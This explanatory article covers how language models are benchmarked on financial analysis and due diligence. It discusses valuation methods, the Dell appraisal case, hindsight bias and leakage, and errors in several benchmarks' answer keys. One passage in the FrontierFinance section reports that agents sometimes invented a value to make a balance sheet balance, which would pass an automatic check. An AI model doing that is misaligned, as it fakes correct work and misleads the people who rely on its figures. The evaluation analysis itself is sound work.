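# Evaluating AI judgment in finance and due diligence when the right answer is disputed

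## What is being tested, and why the right answer is often disputed

Evaluating AI judgment in finance means testing whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reaches sound conclusions when it reads a company's accounts, estimates the company's value or recommends buying it. Due diligence is the investigation that buyers, lenders and investors carry out before they commit money to a company. Some parts of it resemble bookkeeping, and anyone with the documents can check them. Other parts are estimates on which experienced professionals differ, sometimes by more than a factor of two. A test that treats one professional's estimate as the truth will mark good work as wrong.

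### What an analyst reads and produces

An analyst studying a listed company starts with its filings, the reports it must publish by law. In the United States, these include an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and a Form 8-K after certain events, according to the page *Form 10-K* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The annual report contains financial statements audited by an outside accounting firm, a section on the business and a section on its risks. Companies generally list these risks in order of importance, according to the SEC's guide *How to Read a 10-K*.

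A buyer wants to see more than that. In an acquisition, the seller lets possible buyers who have promised secrecy into a data room, a collection of confidential documents. It typically holds customer contracts, loan agreements, leases, tax records and management's forecasts. Reviewing it all can be very expensive. When the investment firm Blackstone considered a bid for the computer maker Dell in 2013, it spent more than $25 million and assembled a diligence team that filled a ballroom, according to the Delaware judge Laster (2016) in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc*.

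After reading the documents, the analyst produces a valuation and a diligence memo that sets out what the documents revealed and what could go wrong. Both inform a recommendation to the investment committee, the senior people who vote on the deal. They may buy, walk away, or ask for a lower price or more protection in the contract.

The valuation is usually in a spreadsheet that analysts call a financial model, which is unrelated to a language model. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst builds one. The analyst reconstructs the company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement from its reported history, projects them several years ahead under explicit assumptions, and converts the projections into a value per share. According to an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, human experts need 13 to 16 hours for the three linked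 statements alone.

### Two ways to value a company

Suppose a private equity fund is thinking of buying Calder Pumps, a maker of industrial pumps. The fund's analyst might begin with a discounted-cash-flow (DCF) valuation, which treats a company as worth the cash it will produce, with future cash worth less than cash today. The analyst discounts future cash at the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which is the return that the company's lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much of the funding each group provides.

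Suppose the analyst expects Calder to produce $10 million, $11 million and $12 million of cash over the next three years, with cash flow then growing by 2% a year for ever. The discount rate is the WACC, 10%. A standard formula converts all the cash flows after year three into a single sum, the terminal value, by dividing year four's cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate. This gives $12 million × 1.02 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $153 million.

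| | Cash, $ million | Divided by | Value today, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 1.10 | 9.09 |
| Year 2 | 11 | 1.10² | 9.09 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 1.10³ | 9.02 |
| Terminal value | 153 | 1.10³ | 114.95 |
| Total | | | 142.15 |

Calder owes $30 million more than it holds in cash, so its shares are worth about $112 million.

About four fifths of the $142 million valuation comes from the years after the forecast ends, so it depends on two assumptions that nobody can look up, the WACC and the growth rate. Changing each by one percentage point from the $142 million case moves the valuation a long way, even with the same three years of cash flow. A WACC of 9% and growth of 3% give $187 million, while 11% and 1% give $115 million.

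The second method is quicker. The analyst takes Calder's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), say $18 million, and multiplies it by what buyers have recently paid for similar companies. At eight times EBITDA, Calder is worth $144 million. The analyst has to judge which companies count as similar and what profit figure to use. If the seller reached $18 million by leaving out $2 million of legal costs as a one-off, and the buyer thinks such costs will recur, the buyer's valuation is $16 million lower. Investors also have to estimate the multiple at which they will sell. Silver Lake, the private equity firm that joined Dell's founder in eventually buying the company, showed its banks a chart in which its yearly return was 15.6% if it sold Dell at three times EBITDA and 38.8% at six times, assuming no further cost savings.

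### Three kinds of question in one deal

Suppose Calder sells 35% of its output to a single water utility, which can cancel the contract if Calder changes owner. The fund would borrow $80 million of the $140 million price. To judge whether the fund should buy Calder, the analyst has to answer many smaller questions, which differ in what could prove an answer wrong.

Some questions have a checkable answer, such as whether Calder's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity, whether the revenue in the spreadsheet matches the audited accounts, or whether the contract contains a particular cancellation clause. Graders can catch a wrong answer by checking the arithmetic or reading the document, and two graders who look at the same page will nearly always agree.

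Whether 2% is a defensible growth rate is a matter of judgment. So is whether the clause is a material risk, meaning one large enough to change the price or the decision. One lawyer might call it a reason to walk away, since a third of sales would depend on the utility's goodwill. Another might point out that the utility would need a year and a half to approve a new supplier and will probably use the clause only to bargain. Neither has made a mistake. A judgment is bad if it rests on a false premise, has a hole in its reasoning, or produces a figure that no competent person would defend, but not merely because a colleague would choose a different figure. A growth rate of 6% forever would have Calder outgrow the whole economy, and a memo that treats the clause as harmless because its author misread it fails even if its conclusion sounds sensible.

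Other questions are about the future, such as whether the utility will cancel within a year or whether Calder will default on the $80 million. Events settle these, but late, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. If an analyst put the chance of default at 10% and Calder defaults, that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because one in ten such companies should default, so it takes many forecasts to tell whether the estimate was sound. And if the fund turns down the deal, nobody learns whether Calder could have carried the debt.

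An analyst can copy the revenue wrongly, assume too much growth, and still happen to reach the same price as a careful expert. A grader who sees only the final price cannot tell the two analyses apart.

### Two experts, one company: the Dell case

Delaware law allows shareholders who reject the price in a merger to ask a court for the fair value of their shares. Some of Dell's shareholders did so after Michael Dell and Silver Lake took the company private in October 2013 at $13.75 a share. Their expert, Bradford Cornell, valued the shares at $28.61 each, while Dell's expert, Glenn Hubbard, valued them at $12.68. Both used a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis to value the company as of the same day, yet their valuations were about $28 billion apart. Laster, the judge who had to decide between them, called them "highly distinguished scholars of valuation science" and described the problem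 as recurring.

Most of the gap came from the cash flow forecasts. Dell's management had identified $3.3 billion of possible cost savings, and the consulting firm BCG had prepared one forecast in which Dell achieved 25% of them and another in which it achieved 75%. Operating profit for fiscal 2017 was $3.82 billion in the first forecast and $5.50 billion in the second. Hubbard started from the 25% forecast and adjusted it, mainly for newer data on falling PC sales. Cornell averaged the two, then averaged the result with a forecast Silver Lake had made for its banks, to which he added another $1 billion of savings.

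Cornell and Hubbard also differed on many other assumptions, and not always in the direction that helped their clients. Cornell, who argued for the high value, assumed long-run growth of only 1%, while Hubbard assumed 2%. Cornell applied a 21% tax rate throughout. Hubbard used 17.8% at first but 35.8% for the terminal period, because he assumed Dell would eventually pay full US tax on its worldwide profits. He also subtracted about $10.25 billion, or roughly $5.80 a share, for working capital, restricted cash and possible tax bills.

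In the discount rate, the experts agreed on one input: the risk-free rate of 3.31%, the return on an investment with practically no risk of default, which an analyst can largely read off the market. Laster had to choose the rest. He took a beta (a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market) of 1.31, an equity risk premium (the extra return that investors want for holding shares) of 6.11%, a 4.95% cost of debt, and funding that was three quarters equity. With the 21% tax rate, since interest is tax-deductible, the arithmetic is:

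WACC = 0.75 × (3.31% + 1.31 × 6.11%) + 0.25 × 4.95% × (1 − 0.21) = 9.46%

Any competent student can check that line, but every number in it except the 3.31% was in dispute. Laster then ran the DCF twice, getting $16.43 a share from Hubbard's adjusted forecast and $18.81 from an adjusted version of the banks' forecast. He had "no reason to prefer one realistic case over the other", so he averaged the two to get $17.62.

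The gap between Cornell and Hubbard probably exaggerates how far neutral analysts would differ, because experts in a lawsuit work for a side. But JPMorgan, which was advising the committee of Dell's board that handled the sale, also produced widely different values without an opponent. In one October 2012 presentation, its DCF analysis valued Dell at $20.00 to $27.00 a share on management's forecast, $15.25 to $19.25 on the consensus of Wall Street analysts, and $9.50 to $11.50 on the most pessimistic of the Wall Street forecasts it used. Outside the courts, too, Lu and colleagues found that analysts who value the same company independently often reach very different values.

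In December 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the $17.62 valuation because Laster had given the deal price no weight, as the shareholders' lawyer Mackintosh (2018) recounts in *Settling Dissenters’ Motion for Approval of Settlement*. In May 2018 Dell's lawyer, Williams (2018), told the court in the letter *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* that a group of funds led by Magnetar would accept the deal price of $13.75 plus interest. Nearly all the remaining claimants settled for $13.83 plus interest, and no court ever set a final value. A language model that valued Dell at $14 would be about right measured against the deal price, but 20% too low measured against $17.62, the only figure that a judge worked out in full.

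### How a benchmark turns this work into a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems face the same test. The answer key is whatever the grader compares an output with. For Calder's balance sheet, the key is an accounting identity that either holds or fails. For the growth rate, it could be one expert's figure or a practice range, which is the span of values that professionals use. For a default, it is whether the default later happened. Open-ended work such as a memo needs a rubric, a written list of criteria that the grader marks one by one. The criteria might be that the memo mentions the cancellation clause, estimates the sales at stake, and proposes what to do about them.

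Each task also needs an as-of date, the date at which the decision is set, and the system may use only what was available by then. In GAUGE, a benchmark built by Lu and colleagues, an agent (a language model that can use tools) receives three years of audited accounts and an as-of date, and has no internet access. It does not see other analysts' forecasts, because it has to produce its own. It must return a valuation workbook, a short investment memo with three to five claims that facts could prove false, and a file that traces every key assumption to a source. Code checks whatever has a definite answer, and a rubric or rules cover matters of judgment, with some of the rules based on ranges used in practice. If the workbook contains information from after the as-of date, the total score is capped.

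Courts have a similar rule. Fair value in Delaware rests on facts "known or which could be ascertained as of the date of the merger", in the words of a 1950 judgment that Laster quotes. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Laster reduced one of Hubbard's deductions because of a presentation from April 2014, six months after the merger, in which Dell disclosed that it had gained access to $0.8 billion of restricted cash before the closing. The same presentation also reassured him about his average of two forecasts, which implied $1.63 billion of cost savings, close to the $1.6 billion that Dell reported for a fiscal year still running when the merger closed. A judge may have good reasons to use such a document, but a benchmark author who copied the $17.62 into an answer key would be grading models partly on a document that did not exist on the as-of date.

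### Hindsight in people, leakage in models

Later knowledge can spoil a test from two sides. Suppose the Calder deal was real and closed in 2021, the utility cancelled its contract in 2023, and an expert writes the answer key in 2026. Knowing about the cancellation, the expert feels that it was always likely and puts the clause at the top of the list of risks. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, and psychologists have measured it in many experiments. The related outcome bias would lead the expert to call the purchase a bad decision because it turned out badly, even if it was reasonable given what the fund knew in 2021.

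Now a language model trained on text up to 2025 takes the test. If that text included news of the lost contract, or if the model's search tool can find it, the model may also put the clause first and seem skilled at reading contracts, even if it analyzed nothing. This is outcome leakage, which researchers also call look-ahead bias. The two faults can make each other harder to detect, because an answer key biased by hindsight gives credit for the same answer that leakage produces, while a model that weighed the clause fairly on the evidence of 2021 loses marks.

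Hindsight bias and leakage need separate remedies. To prevent hindsight bias, a benchmark author can have the answer key written before the outcome is known, or by experts who do not know it. To prevent leakage, the author needs cases that ended after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has learned little or nothing, and must disable any search tool that can retrieve information from after the as-of date. Having experts seal the key in 2021 does not prevent a model from having learned about events in 2023 during training. A grader who knows the outcome can still mark down a model that learned nothing after 2020.

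## Building tasks from public filings

Most finance tests start from public filings, because anyone can read them and each one has a date. The test's author picks companies and periods, writes the questions, works out each answer and records its source, gets a second person to check it, and decides what a model may search. Each step can go wrong, and several published answer keys contain mistakes that a careful reader can find in minutes.

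### From a filing to a question

One question in the Finance Agent test, run by the evaluation company Vals AI, is about how many of its own shares Netflix bought in the last quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) lists the expert's steps. The expert searched EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, for Netflix's annual reports for both years, found the table of share purchases in each, and added up the figures for October to December. The quarterly total fell 79%, from 5,477,608 shares in 2023 to 1,165,827 in 2024.

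That answer is factual, but it depends on an exact period. Many companies end their fiscal year in a month other than December. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) traced a 5.6-point gap between Claude's accuracy on US and foreign companies to differences in how companies name their fiscal years. Phrases like "last three quarters" also change meaning as time passes. In early 2026, Vals AI rewrote many of its questions to give absolute dates instead.

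The key should also record the evidence for each answer. Similar figures recur across the sections of a filing, across years and across comparable companies, so a model can give the correct number but take it from the wrong place, as Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) warn in *FinRank*. Graders cannot detect this error if the key contains only the number, such as "79%".

Search tools can matter more than the choice of model. Kim and Huang asked models from three companies 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly when it could query a financial database, but 19.8% when it had only web search. The web search tool returned snippets instead of whole documents, and the model often kept searching without giving an answer. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which owns the database, and they took the answer key from it. An error in the database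 would therefore count in favor of a model that repeats it and against one that reads the original filing correctly.

### FinQA and FinanceBench

Early benchmarks gave the model a document and expected one short answer. FinQA, from 2021, has 8,281 questions on 2,789 financial reports, according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). The model receives an excerpt with a table and some text, and has to pick out the right numbers and combine them, which requires reading and arithmetic but almost no searching and no judgment.

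FinanceBench followed in 2023 with 10,231 questions, of which 150 are public. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes each question as having a reference answer, a justification and the evidence pages in one filing. The filings behind the public questions average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so part of the task is finding the right pages. This was hard at first, and GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system answered 81% of the questions incorrectly or not at all, as *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) recounts.

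FinanceBench requires little judgment. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) categorized the 141 public questions whose documents were still available. Of these, 53 only require the model to look up a single figure, and 47 require a complex calculation. Only nine require it to calculate something and then judge whether the result is healthy, and two require it to explain what drove a change.

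### Finance Agent

In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) had the model search for information instead of giving it the document. They asked people at banks, hedge funds and private equity firms what analysts do with filings, sorted the work into nine types, and had experts write 537 questions. Another expert checked each question. The model gets a web search tool, access to EDGAR, and tools for reading long documents.

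The paper rates 282 of the questions, or 53%, as easy, meaning the model has to find a number, summarize a passage or do a short calculation. Only 47 involve financial modeling, and even these may supply the assumption that analysts would argue about. One asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, counting its cash plus borrowing of up to two times EBITDA, so the model doesn't have to judge whether lenders would really go to two times, or to three.

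The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%, with the nine question types weighted equally. Each question took o3 about three minutes and cost $3.79, compared with 16.8 minutes and $25.66 for an expert.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes version 2, which has 927 questions and a different scoring rule. Each question has several weighted checks, and some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets partial credit according to the weights of the checks it passes. For example, if a question has a dealbreaker worth 5 points and two other checks worth 3 and 2, an answer that passes only the other two scores zero instead of the 50% it would get under ordinary partial credit. This is closer to how a manager would treat a valuation that has the right company and year but the wrong enterprise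 value. Vals AI also reports a stricter figure, the share of answers that pass every check, but it gives the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

In version 2, the best score in each category ranged from 84.8% for earnings analysis to 34.5% for financial modeling. Version 2.1 has since replaced it. On November 19, 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The top nine models were within 2.8 points of each other.

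Vals AI required every version 2 question to have a single correct answer "with no room for competing interpretations", so by design these scores measure little judgment. The harder questions mostly test whether a model can apply industry conventions and track figures accurately across several filings.

Some questions still require judgment. One sample question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020. US insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The printed answer, which passed every check, was no, because Centene as a whole was above the threshold in both years. But according to the same answer, the rule applies plan by plan and Centene had recorded $294 million of rebate liabilities at the end of 2025, so an analyst could make a decent case for yes.

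### BigFinanceBench

In *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) score the derivation and the final answer separately, because a model can get most of an analysis right and still miss the final number. Most of the researchers work at Rogo, which has its own financial-research agent. They had 52 finance professionals write 928 questions, each with a rubric that awards points for finding the right figures, choosing the right definition and doing each calculation. A separate reviewer had to redo the calculation instead of trusting the question writer's number.

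One question is about the software company Dayforce, whose management reported adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) of $410.5 million for 2024. Companies can treat the cost of developing software as an asset, which keeps it out of the current year's expenses. The model must work out how much the profit is overstated "if I think capitalized software expense is a real cost". The answer key subtracts the year's capitalized software spending of $90.1 million to reach $320.4 million. The rubric has 30 lines worth 91 points in total, so a model that finds the reported profit and breaks down the adjustments earns credit even if it gets the last step wrong.

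Analysts disagree about whether to count this spending, but this question requires the model to count it. A smaller disagreement remains. According to the rubric, management had added back $70.7 million of amortization on capitalized software, which is the part of past spending charged to this year. An analyst who reversed only that would get $339.8 million, and I expect some professionals would defend that figure. The instructions to authors were meant to exclude such cases. Any expert using a legitimate method should reach the same figure, and a step belonged in the rubric only if 95 of 100 experts would include it. Wang and colleagues never tested that rule of thumb. The instructions also banned relative dates, yet the printed question uses "last year".

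Calculation accounts for 63.2% of the rubric points, retrieval for 29.5% and definition for 5.8%. The definition points, awarded for choosing a formula or method, come closest to testing judgment. The models differed far more in how often they found every figure and chose every definition correctly than in how well they calculated after doing so. When they had done both, nine of the ten models tested earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points.

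Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied for the best derivation score in that study, at 58.8%, with final-answer scores of 41.5% and 44.3%. The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right final answer 34.9% of the time, against 26.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Flash's derivation score was 2.3 points higher. The better choice may therefore depend on whether a buyer wants work that a colleague can check or only the number.

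A question qualified only if Rogo's agent and at least one other leading system got it wrong. This keeps the test hard, but it also favors questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose question writers get 3% of their draft answers wrong and models correctly answer 60% of the sound questions. Of 1,000 drafts, the filter keeps 388 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 3% to 7%. The reviewer's recalculation is the main protection against these errors.

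### Two benchmarks called FrontierFinance

Two unrelated benchmarks published in 2026 carry this name, so a "FrontierFinance score" means nothing until one knows which.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026), from Kensho and S&P Global, has 25 tasks. In each, the AI must build a complete financial model in a spreadsheet: linked financial statements, a discounted cash flow valuation, a merger, a loan analysis or a leveraged buyout (a purchase funded largely with debt). Experts averaged 18.3 hours per task on the ten they completed, and needed 35 hours for each of the two sets of linked statements, more than twice the designers' estimate. A submission fails immediately if it uses the wrong fiscal period or contains only typed-in numbers with no formulas. Graders then deduct more for mistakes that would take longer to fix.

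Expert graders gave the human analysts 77.2% on those ten tasks, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The agents needed about an hour or less. The humans and agents made different kinds of mistakes. The humans' spreadsheets worked, but some of their forecasts were lazy, such as holding costs at a flat percentage of sales despite a visible trend. The agents read the filings well but linked projections to the wrong years, pasted numbers where formulas belonged, or invented a value to make the balance sheet balance. A spreadsheet with an invented balancing value would have passed an automatic check that assets equal liabilities plus equity.

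This benchmark tests more judgment than the others because the analyst has to choose forecasts and justify them. It still fixes some of the choices. In the buyout of the game company Electronic Arts, for example, the instructions supply deal assumptions that override the filings.

In August, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) at Samaya AI released the other *FrontierFinance*, a set of 220 research questions with 11,543 yes-or-no criteria. Some questions are simple lookups, like the number of employees at US Steel, while others involve screening a whole industry for investments. About 74% of the criteria concern facts to extract, and the rest cover analysis, comparison and views about the future. Samaya's own system came first with 56.0%, and the strongest general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%.

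Zhang and colleagues left out questions that require a prediction and gave every question a date. They say their test differs from FinSearchComp, an earlier benchmark of time-sensitive lookups and longer investigations, and from Finance Agent because it covers the whole investment process. Covering the whole process requires more judgment, but the answer key often reflects one analyst's judgment. According to the Substack newsletter theagenticanalyst, 191 of the 199 criteria for a question about Norwegian Cruise Line reproduce a single hand-built debt model. A competent analyst who made different assumptions would fail nearly all the criteria.

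### Errors in the answer keys

That example comes from an audit of all 220 keys. The auditor, a former hedge fund analyst who competes with Samaya, judged 163 of them faulty in some way and 75 faulty enough that a correct answer would fail. The same newsletter reports earlier findings that 11 of the 500 answers in FinRetrieval (2.2%) were wrong and that 6 of BigFinanceBench's 50 public questions (12%) had problems.

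The FinRetrieval errors were mostly clerical, such as swapped digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. In *From 90% to 100%* (2026), another company, Primer, disputes three of the labels. It argues, for instance, that the satellite company Planet Labs had forecast −$36 million, not −$39 million. Primer reports a perfect score on the 289 questions it attempted, but only after its own staff had ruled on the disagreements. A vendor that reviews only the answers marked wrong will miss any wrong answers that a faulty label marked correct.

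FinanceBench has faults too. Its public release stores the answers in two files, and Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) found that in 15 of 51 numerical cases these differ by a factor of exactly 100. For example, one file gives 1.9% and the other 0.019. A program that compares a model's answer with the wrong file will reject a correct percentage.

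In BigFinanceBench, the newsletter says, some reference answers contradicted their own inputs. It does not name the six questions, but Wang and colleagues print one full key that is worth working through. The question is how much Spotify's executives would receive if somebody bought the company at $800 a share. The rubric credits a model for stating that the founder, Daniel Ek, owns 21.9 million shares, and for multiplying them by the price:

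21.9 million × $800 = $17.5 billion

But the rubric's next figure for Ek is a total of $23.3 billion. Adding $223.7 million and $148.8 million for two other executives brings the overall total to $23.7 billion. No line in the rubric accounts for $5.8 billion of Ek's payout. Stock options could explain the gap, since the rubric requires them to be included, but it doesn't list the number or value of Ek's options. Spotify's disclosures would show whether the rubric contains an error or only omits a step. As the rubric stands, a model that adds up the listed amounts gets $17.9 billion, loses 7 of the 31 points and has its final answer marked wrong.

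An item in Samaya's benchmark is more clearly faulty. The question, dated October 9, 2025, is when the debts of the shopping-mall owner Simon Property Group fall due "as of the latest reported quarter". Large US companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their 10-Q, so the latest report on that date would normally cover the quarter to June 30. All 64 criteria use figures from March 31, so a model that opened the right filing would lose marks wherever the debt had changed. The newsletter also seems mistaken in calling the answer key two quarters out of date, since only one newer quarter would normally have been reported by then.

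The faults above occurred even though both teams had checked their answer keys. Zhang and colleagues describe two expert panels, one of which verified that each criterion could be judged against public evidence. The BigFinanceBench review log contains substantive comments or corrections on 81% of the questions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

The auditor is a competitor, which is a reason to check its findings. It mixed 73 of the keys it had judged bad enough to fail a correct answer with 20 it had judged sound, removed the labels, and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic examine them. Both models found a problem in 67 of the 73 and in five of the 20. This supports the claim that many keys have faults, but it doesn't settle how serious the faults are. The OpenAI model rated 54 of the 73 as bad enough to fail a correct answer and the Anthropic model rated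 29 that way, with 26 in common. As a share of all 220 questions, that is between 12% and 25%, compared with the auditor's 34%.

The auditor also found that all eleven systems scored worse in the categories with more faulty keys. This is weaker evidence because open-ended questions are hard both to answer and to write keys for, so the pattern would appear even if the faulty keys didn't lower any scores.

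### What a 12% faulty key does to a score

Suppose 12% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. Suppose also that model A answers 70% of the questions correctly and model B 67%, and that each model is equally accurate whether the key is right or wrong. Each question is worth one mark, with no partial credit. If neither model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key, both can earn marks only on the other 88% of questions. A scores 0.88 × 70% = 61.6% and B scores 59.0%. Both scores are about eight points too low, and even a perfect model would score only 88%, but A still ranks ahead of B.

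The ranking may be wrong if one model tends to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answer key, for example by drawing on the same faulty database or reading an ambiguous question the same way.

| Assumption about the faulty questions | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key has no faults | 70.0% | 67.0% | 3.0 |
| Neither model matches the wrong answers | 61.6% | 59.0% | 2.6 |
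| Only B matches them, a third of the time | 61.6% | 63.0% | −1.4 |
| Only A matches them, a third of the time | 65.6% | 59.0% | 6.6 |

B overtakes A once it matches the key's wrong answers 22 percentage points more often than A does, because 0.12 × 22 covers the 2.6-point gap between them. A three-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that A is better. It is weaker still on a 50-question test, where three points is one and a half questions and six questions have faulty keys. Partial credit reduces the error when the fault affects a minor criterion, but not when it affects a dealbreaker.

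The 12% estimate comes from six faulty questions in a sample of 50, so the rate across all 928 questions could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%.

Even a 2.2% error rate in the answer key matters when models score near the top. The best system on FinRetrieval missed 46 questions, so the 11 faulty answers could account for up to a quarter of its apparent errors. They could also have raised its score if the same mistakes were in the database it searched. It led the runner-up by one question, or 0.2 points.

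Correcting answer keys has changed rankings in another field. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues examined two benchmarks for turning plain-language questions into database queries and found faults in 52.8% and 66.1% of the items they checked. When they re-ran five leading methods on a corrected benchmark, the relative changes in score ranged from −3% to +31%, and some methods shifted in the ranking by as many as three places.

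Anyone can run that kind of check on a public answer key. Vals AI bases its version 2 scores only on 450 private questions, which prevents developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them.

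## Building tasks from deal documents

Few people outside a deal see its data room, and losing bidders usually have to destroy their copies of the documents. A test author therefore cannot pick a company and look up the answer, as they could with public filings. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), a study of AI agents in auditing, used invented records because the industry does not permit controlled experiments on clients' financial documents, even by people who work with them.

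A 10-K follows a set format and contains audited accounts, whereas a data room mixes management's sales pitch, lenders' spreadsheets, board minutes, superseded drafts and emails, written at different times by people with different interests. Two of these documents may give different profits for the same year, and the analyst has to decide which figure to use.

Sometimes the most important fact is that a document is missing. The SEC specifies what a 10-K must contain, but a seller's data room contains whatever the seller put there. If Calder's water utility has to consent to the sale but hasn't, no file records that. A keyword search is little help here, so a reviewer has to read the contract, know that a consent letter should exist, and notice that it doesn't.

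Because deal documents are confidential, test designers have disguised those from real deals, invented a company and all its documents, or simulated a whole office where work arrives by email.

### Real deals with the names removed

Hahn, Shibata and colleagues (2026) built the 21 tasks in *DeepFinance* from real data on private equity and investment banking work. They removed identifying details, which also makes it harder for a model to recognize a deal and recall how it ended. Each task takes a professional 27.1 hours on average and has a request of about 240 words and a data room of about 19 files. The request describes what the deal team needs, and the agent has to work out the steps.

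Experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task. Some cover the output, such as whether a total is right. Others cover the workflow (whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence) or judgment (whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions). Graders therefore look at both the finished workbook and the agent's trajectory, which is the record of what it opened, calculated and revised.

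Hahn and colleagues ran 22 model configurations ten times on every task. GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 54.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 54.3%. These scores are too close for the test to rank the four models. Ten runs average out the variation between attempts at a task, but with only 21 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Astra still runs from 49.5% to 66.2%. The models differed much more clearly in cost, at $6.73 per task for Astra and $1.17 for Sol.

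The agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they used an incorrect earnings subtotal to work out how much a company could borrow. In a drug royalty task, they correctly applied the payment caps and milestone rules to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel. When a chief financial officer and an analyst disagreed, the agents made little effort to reconcile their views.

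Another benchmark of disguised deals, the Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, comes from the startup Halluminate. Practicing deal professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 problems, which are drawn from private transactions. The best of seven models averaged 51%, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). One task asks the agent to mark up a statement of work, the part of a contract that lists what a supplier will do. The agent gets a 160-file data room, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The deal terms change along the way, so it has to find the latest instruction on each point and leave the rest of the contract alone. Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later message had replaced.

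Westworld awards points only for the final output, and Hahn and colleagues object to this. Their objection seems stronger for valuations, where a bad assumption can still produce a plausible price, than for contract markups. A marked-up contract shows every change the agent made, so a grader who has the correct version can see most of what went wrong.

### The Corliss task

Hahn and colleagues describe one DeepFinance task in detail. An investment firm, Pinecrest, wants to buy Corliss, a parts manufacturer. Declan, on the other side of the negotiation, wants $50.5 million at completion, the day the sale takes effect, plus $3 million later if two new parts for the Quarrie program go into production. The investment committee meets this afternoon, and a colleague asks what Pinecrest would have to pay at completion on Declan's terms, what those terms would cost in total, and what price to propose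 to the committee.

The reference solution first calculates the most Pinecrest should pay. It multiplies Corliss's EBITDA by the median multiple of similar companies to get the enterprise value, the value of the whole business before subtracting debt. The table shows this calculation in millions of dollars, next to the same calculation with a different EBITDA.

| Step | Reference solution | With the other EBITDA | What settles it |
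|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 7.520 | 7.180 | Judgment about which customer programs to count |
| Multiple | 8.735 | 8.735 | Judgment about which companies are similar, then arithmetic |
| Enterprise value | 65.684 | 62.7 | Arithmetic |
| Net debt | −11.290 | −11.290 | Records, and a convention about what counts as debt |
| Working capital | −0.517 | −0.517 | Records, and a view of the normal level |
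| Equity value | 53.877 | 50.9 | Arithmetic |

The lower EBITDA, $7.180 million, is last year's profit after the analyst has corrected the company's books against its records. The higher one, $7.520 million, is the profit Pinecrest can expect to continue. Multiplying the $340,000 difference by the valuation multiple gives about $3 million of equity value. An agent that stopped after correcting the books would set Pinecrest's limit about $3 million too low, even if it had done the accounting well.

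To get from one EBITDA to the other, the analyst has to decide whether Quarrie counts. Both parts need the same approval from a quality board, which has a 95% chance of being granted, and then each needs its own field trial, with a 90% chance of success. The chance that both go into production is therefore:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%

Both parts together have a 76.95% chance, which is below the 80% threshold in Pinecrest's pricing framework, so the solution counts none of Quarrie's expected profit. Calculating that chance is just arithmetic once the analyst has seen that the parts share one approval. But the analyst also has to choose whether to apply the threshold to both parts together or to each separately, because either part alone has an 85.5% chance and would pass. Whether counting them separately is wrong depends on the framework's wording. At a firm without such a framework, many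 analysts would count 76.95% of Quarrie's expected profit instead of none.

The price comes from another part of the file. A group of shareholders called Hale must receive $18.5 million in cash at completion, and the share rights determine the total price needed to give them that amount. The sale mandate lets the buyer, Pinecrest, choose the completion date. If it chooses April 1, 2026, after the third anniversary of one class of shares, the necessary price falls from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. The recommended offer in the solution is the lower amount in cash, with no later payment.

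Declan's structure would need $50.603 million at completion on the same date, slightly more than he asked for. Adding the later payment, weighted by its probability, gives an expected cost of:

50.603 + 0.7695 × 3.000 = $52.91 million

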